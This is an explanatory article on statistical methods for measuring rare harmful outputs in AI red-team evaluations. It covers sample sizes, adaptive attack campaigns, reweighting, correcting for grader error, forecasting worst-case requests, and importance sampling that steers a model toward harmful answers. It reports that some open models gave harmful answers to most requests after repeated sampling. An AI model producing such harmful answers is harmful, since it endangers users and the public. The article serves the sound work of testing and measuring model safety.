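| 0.1% | 59% | 12% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 95% | 81% | under 0.1% |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 98% | 37% |

A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares the number of items in eight test suites with the number needed to support claims about harms. The suites, the largest of which had 2,100 items, were large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

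Kaur measures a result by how much it should change someone's belief. Suppose a model's harm rate is 0.5% if a new safeguard works and 1% if it doesn't. The model is about 14 times as likely to get through 520 prompts without a failure at the lower rate, so a clean result raises the odds that the safeguard works about 14-fold. If the two rates are 0.05% and 0.1%, the same result raises the odds only about 1.3-fold.

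How much evidence a developer needs depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the two failure rates seem equally likely before the test. Release then requires 914 prompts without a failure if the higher rate is 1%, but 92,096 if it is 0.01%. Kaur concludes that developers who can't test that many prompts should stop enlarging the benchmark and rely on other kinds of evidence.

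Kaur also argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. At a harm rate of 1%, zero failures in 520 prompts carry 1.4 times as much information as one failure. A model with that rate would fail about five times in 520 prompts, so zero and one are both fewer than expected and both favour the lower rate. One failure favours the higher rate only when that rate is below about 0.27%. Even so, a failure that testers can reproduce proves that the model can cause the harm, which no number of clean trials can rule out.

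### When trials are not independent or typical

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but test makers often write many versions of the same prompt. If a model handles one version safely, it will probably handle the others safely too, so they add less information than new prompts would. Survey statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent items by dividing the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of versions in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With 25 versions of each prompt and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so a test of 1,000 prompts gives about as much information as 294 independent ones. If the model has no failures on that test, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1% instead of 0.3%.

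An expert who adapts each attack to the model's last answer poses a similar problem. A hundred attempts in one such campaign count as one trial in Kaur's analysis, because each attempt depends on the ones before it. A good campaign can still provide more evidence than thousands of fixed prompts. If it would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of safe ones, a failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. If unsafe models fail on 0.1% of a fixed benchmark's prompts and safe ones on 0.05%, a model would have to pass about 4,400 prompts without a failure to raise the odds as much.

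By contrast, a campaign that succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models gives no evidence about whether a model is safe, so a high success rate doesn't make an attack a good test. To measure how often a campaign exposes an unsafe model, testers can try it on a model they know is capable of the harm. Kaur notes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report the result. Without that result, a reader can't tell whether an attack failed because the model is safe or because the attack is weak.

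Running more trials doesn't make up for testing the wrong cases. Kaur compared two benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other over three times as much as they resembled the queries. But the queries came mostly from ordinary users, and the benchmarks may be closer to what real attackers type. Nobody has published a large enough collection of real attacks to check this.

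### Testing more of the risky cases

Failures are often concentrated in a small part of a system's traffic. Suppose 1% of requests to an assistant are sensitive, and it fails on 2% of those and on 0.01% of the rest. Its true failure rate is

0.01 × 2% + 0.99 × 0.01% = 0.03%

If a system fails on 0.03% of real requests, a random sample of 10,000 would contain about three failures, too few for a reliable estimate. A test with 5,000 sensitive and 5,000 ordinary requests would contain about 100 failures, but its 1% failure rate would be more than 30 times the true rate. Weighting the failure rate for each type of request by that type's share of real traffic corrects the estimate to 0.03%.

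But the half-and-half test is not the best choice here. The table shows the standard error of the reweighted estimate as a share of the true rate, for 10,000 requests in total.

| Share of sensitive requests in the test | Expected failures | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (as in real traffic) | 3 | 58% |
| 12% | 25 | 38% |
| 50% | 100 | 47% |

A third of the real failures come from ordinary requests, but 5,000 ordinary requests produce an average of only 0.5 failures. The half-and-half test therefore measures the failure rate on sensitive requests very precisely but leaves the rate on ordinary requests uncertain. Adding risky cases helps most when nearly all failures occur among them, and even then the test needs enough ordinary cases to confirm that few failures occur elsewhere.

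Reweighting also depends on knowing each kind of request's share of real traffic. If 3% of requests are sensitive but the tester assumes 1%, the estimate is 0.03% when the true failure rate is 0.07%. A tester who knows only that the share is between 0.5% and 3% should report a range of 0.02% to 0.07%. Even with the right shares, the estimate will be wrong if the sensitive requests in the test are harder or easier than those in use. And if the test leaves out a kind of request, the tester has no failure rate to multiply by its share.

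### Sampling with known weights at Pinterest

A company with access to its own traffic can choose the weights instead of guessing them. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to banned content. Each day, a program samples items from the site's logs, favoring those that many people have seen or that an automatic filter flags as risky. It records each item's chance of being picked, and a language model then labels whether the item breaks the rules.

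To estimate the share of views that go to banned items, Pinterest divides each sampled item's views by its chance of selection. It then divides the sum for the banned items by the sum for all sampled items. An item ten times less likely to be picked therefore counts ten times as much per view. Every item has some chance of selection, including those the filter rates as safe. A poor filter makes the estimate less precise, but the weights still correct for the uneven chances of selection.

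In three policy areas, sampling by risk as well as views yielded 6 to 11 times as many banned items for the same amount of labelling. Very uneven weights reduce this gain because a few items can dominate the estimate. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. If half of 1,000 items have a weight of 1 and half have a weight of 9, the effective sample size is about 610.

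Pinterest keeps the actual rates confidential, so outsiders can't check the estimates. Dobi and colleagues also say that in many policy areas, day-to-day changes in the estimate come more from shifts in the mix of topics and from labelling mistakes than from sampling. Labelling more items doesn't remove the labeller's systematic mistakes.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

When failures are rare, even a very accurate grader can report many more of them than there are. A grader is a detector, so with π as the true failure rate, *s* as its sensitivity and *f* as its false-positive rate, the share of cases it flags is

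flagged share = sπ + f(1 − π)

Suppose the true failure rate is 0.01%, and the grader has 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity. Out of a million cases, 100 are failures and the grader flags 90 of them. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 999,900, or about 1,000. The reported rate is 0.11%, about 11 times the true one.

Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating Prevalence from the Results of a Screening Test*, solved this equation for the true rate. Multiplying out the right-hand side gives f + π(s − f), so

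π = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

With the numbers above, this is (0.00109 − 0.001)/(0.9 − 0.001), or 0.01%, which matches the true rate. The same formula corrects the estimate for the conference whose detector flagged 1.8% of submissions when 1% of authors had broken the rules. With 80% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate, it gives the true 1%.

For very rare failures, a small error in the estimate of *f* can make the corrected rate badly wrong. If the grader's false-positive rate is 0.1% but a tester estimates it at 0.09%, the corrected failure rate doubles to 0.02%. If the tester estimates it at 0.11%, the corrected failure rate is negative. To estimate *f* to within 0.01 percentage points, people would have to check around 380,000 harmless cases.

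Checking the flagged cases by hand usually takes less work. In the example, people would review about 1,090 flags out of a million cases and find 90 real failures. Dividing 90 by the grader's sensitivity of 90% gives the correct total of 100 failures. The tester still has to know the sensitivity, but an error there distorts the estimate less. If the tester assumes 90% but the grader catches only 80% of failures, the estimate is too low by about a ninth.

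The formula also helps interpret OpenAI's forecasts. A grader's false positives can't exceed its total flags, so a real rate of 4 flags per 100,000 replies means that the grader wrongly flags at most about 4 in 100,000, apart from sampling error. But the low total doesn't show whether most of those flags are correct or how many failures the grader missed.

Dobi and colleagues at Pinterest treat the correction as optional. In daily use, they prefer to report the simpler, uncorrected figure and track the grader's error rates separately. They can still detect changes this way as long as those error rates stay stable, but the published figure includes any constant error.

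### How much of the web AI has written

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, used both reweighting and a correction for detector error. They sampled 5.1 million web pages from 71 snapshots taken between 2019 and 2026. They oversampled pages from the most widely linked sites, which are few, then weighted each type of page by its share of all pages. They estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text written or edited by AI.

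The researchers set their main detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of the human-written texts in a benchmark. To measure its false-positive rate on real web pages, they ran it on pages from before 2022, when almost nobody published AI-written text. It flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. A commercial detector flagged 2 of 20,100 pages sampled from the same period, which suggests that nearly all of the main detector's flags were mistakes.

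Using the benchmark's false-positive rate could have produced a badly wrong estimate. If the detector flags 30% of mixed-language pages and has a sensitivity of 72.5%, the estimated share of pages that AI contributed to is 41% with a false-positive rate of 1%, but 3% with a rate of 28.5%.

Sensitivity was harder to measure because nobody knows which recent pages AI wrote. The researchers had to use labelled collections of text, and they excluded one that the detector's developers had drawn on for training. Including it would have raised the measured sensitivity for fully AI-written English text from 72.5% to 89.9% and lowered the estimated share of such text by about a fifth. For other languages, the measured sensitivity was only 36%, and the available examples came from 2023 models.

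Visokay and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that estimates the share of AI text and the error rates together, instead of inserting fixed error rates into the formula. The model lets the error rates differ between kinds of page and widens the interval for the share of AI text to reflect uncertainty about them. For August 2026, the interval runs from 22.9% to 24.4%. Such a narrow interval is justified only if the model's assumptions are right, including the assumption that the detectors recognise AI text on the web about as well as they do in the labelled texts.

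### Predicting the worst request from a small sample

All these methods work only if testing produces at least some failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures that had not yet appeared in testing. A language model may answer the same request differently each time, so each request has its own probability of producing a harmful answer. Even a request that the model always seems to refuse may have a one-in-a-million chance of producing one. These small probabilities show which requests are most likely to cause a failure, and how quickly the highest probability rises as the number of requests grows.

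The researchers estimate the probability of failure for every request in a small test and take the ten highest. They fit a line relating these probabilities to how rare such requests are, then extend it to a larger number of requests. The line is straight on a scale where each tenfold increase in the number of requests shrinks the exponent of the probability by the same proportion.

Suppose the worst of 100 requests typically has a 10⁻⁶ probability of causing harm, and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. With ten times as many requests, the size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If each further tenfold increase has the same effect, it shrinks to about 2.7 for 10,000 requests and 1.8 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 requests would then cause harm about once in 60 attempts, compared with once in 10,000 for the worst of 1,000.

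Jones and colleagues tested this on two Claude models from 2024 and on earlier versions of them without safety training, using requests for instructions on making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. In a wider set of tests, the forecast for the worst request was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. That forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on the average request.

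A factor of ten is a wide margin for a safety decision, and a forecast that is too low could lead a developer to release a dangerous model. The forecasts depend heavily on the ten worst requests, so another small sample could give a different forecast. In most of the tests, the researchers also calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which is quicker than judging whole answers but less representative of what users receive. The method also assumes that users' requests come from the same population as the test requests, which isn't true when attackers learn from each refusal.

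### Making a rare answer common, then correcting for it

Measuring the small probability of harm for each request can itself require many attempts. If a request causes a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, 500 attempts will show no harm 95% of the time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling, which reweights a model's answers instead of its users' requests.

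They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, and collect answers from this unsafe version. For each harmful answer, they calculate how likely the original model and the unsafe version each were to write it. The estimate is

harm rate = average of (1 if the answer is harmful, otherwise 0) × (probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version)

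Suppose 20% of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and each harmful answer was 2,000 times as likely under that version as under the original. The original model's harm rate is then 0.20/2,000, or one in 10,000. The estimate is most precise when the unsafe version produces the same harmful answers as the original, only more often. If it produces different ones, a few answers with large weights can dominate the estimate. To reduce this risk, the researchers mix the two models or switch back to the original partway through an answer.

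On 313 harmful requests, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling to produce about the same estimates, and 500 answers were enough to estimate rates near one in 10,000. But it requires access to a model's internal activity and to the exact probability of each answer, which a developer has but an outside tester of a closed model usually lacks. The study tested five open models, mostly with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

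Those models also looked less safe after repeated attempts. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when the researchers took only the model's most likely answer. After 10,000 random answers to each request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%. A language model judged the answers, and a judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests even if every answer were safe. Such errors probably aren't the main explanation, because the same judge flagged answers to only 18% of the requests for another model, Olmo-3-7B. However, the judge may make more mistakes on some models' answers than on others'.

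Small changes in a request's wording, even without any attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. An exact estimate for one wording therefore poorly predicts what will happen when thousands of people ask for the same thing in their own words. Angell and colleagues address this by estimating the probability for many requests and extrapolating to unseen ones, as Jones and colleagues did. Both steps depend on a sample of requests that resembles real use, and past conversations can't provide one for a tool or ability that no earlier model had.
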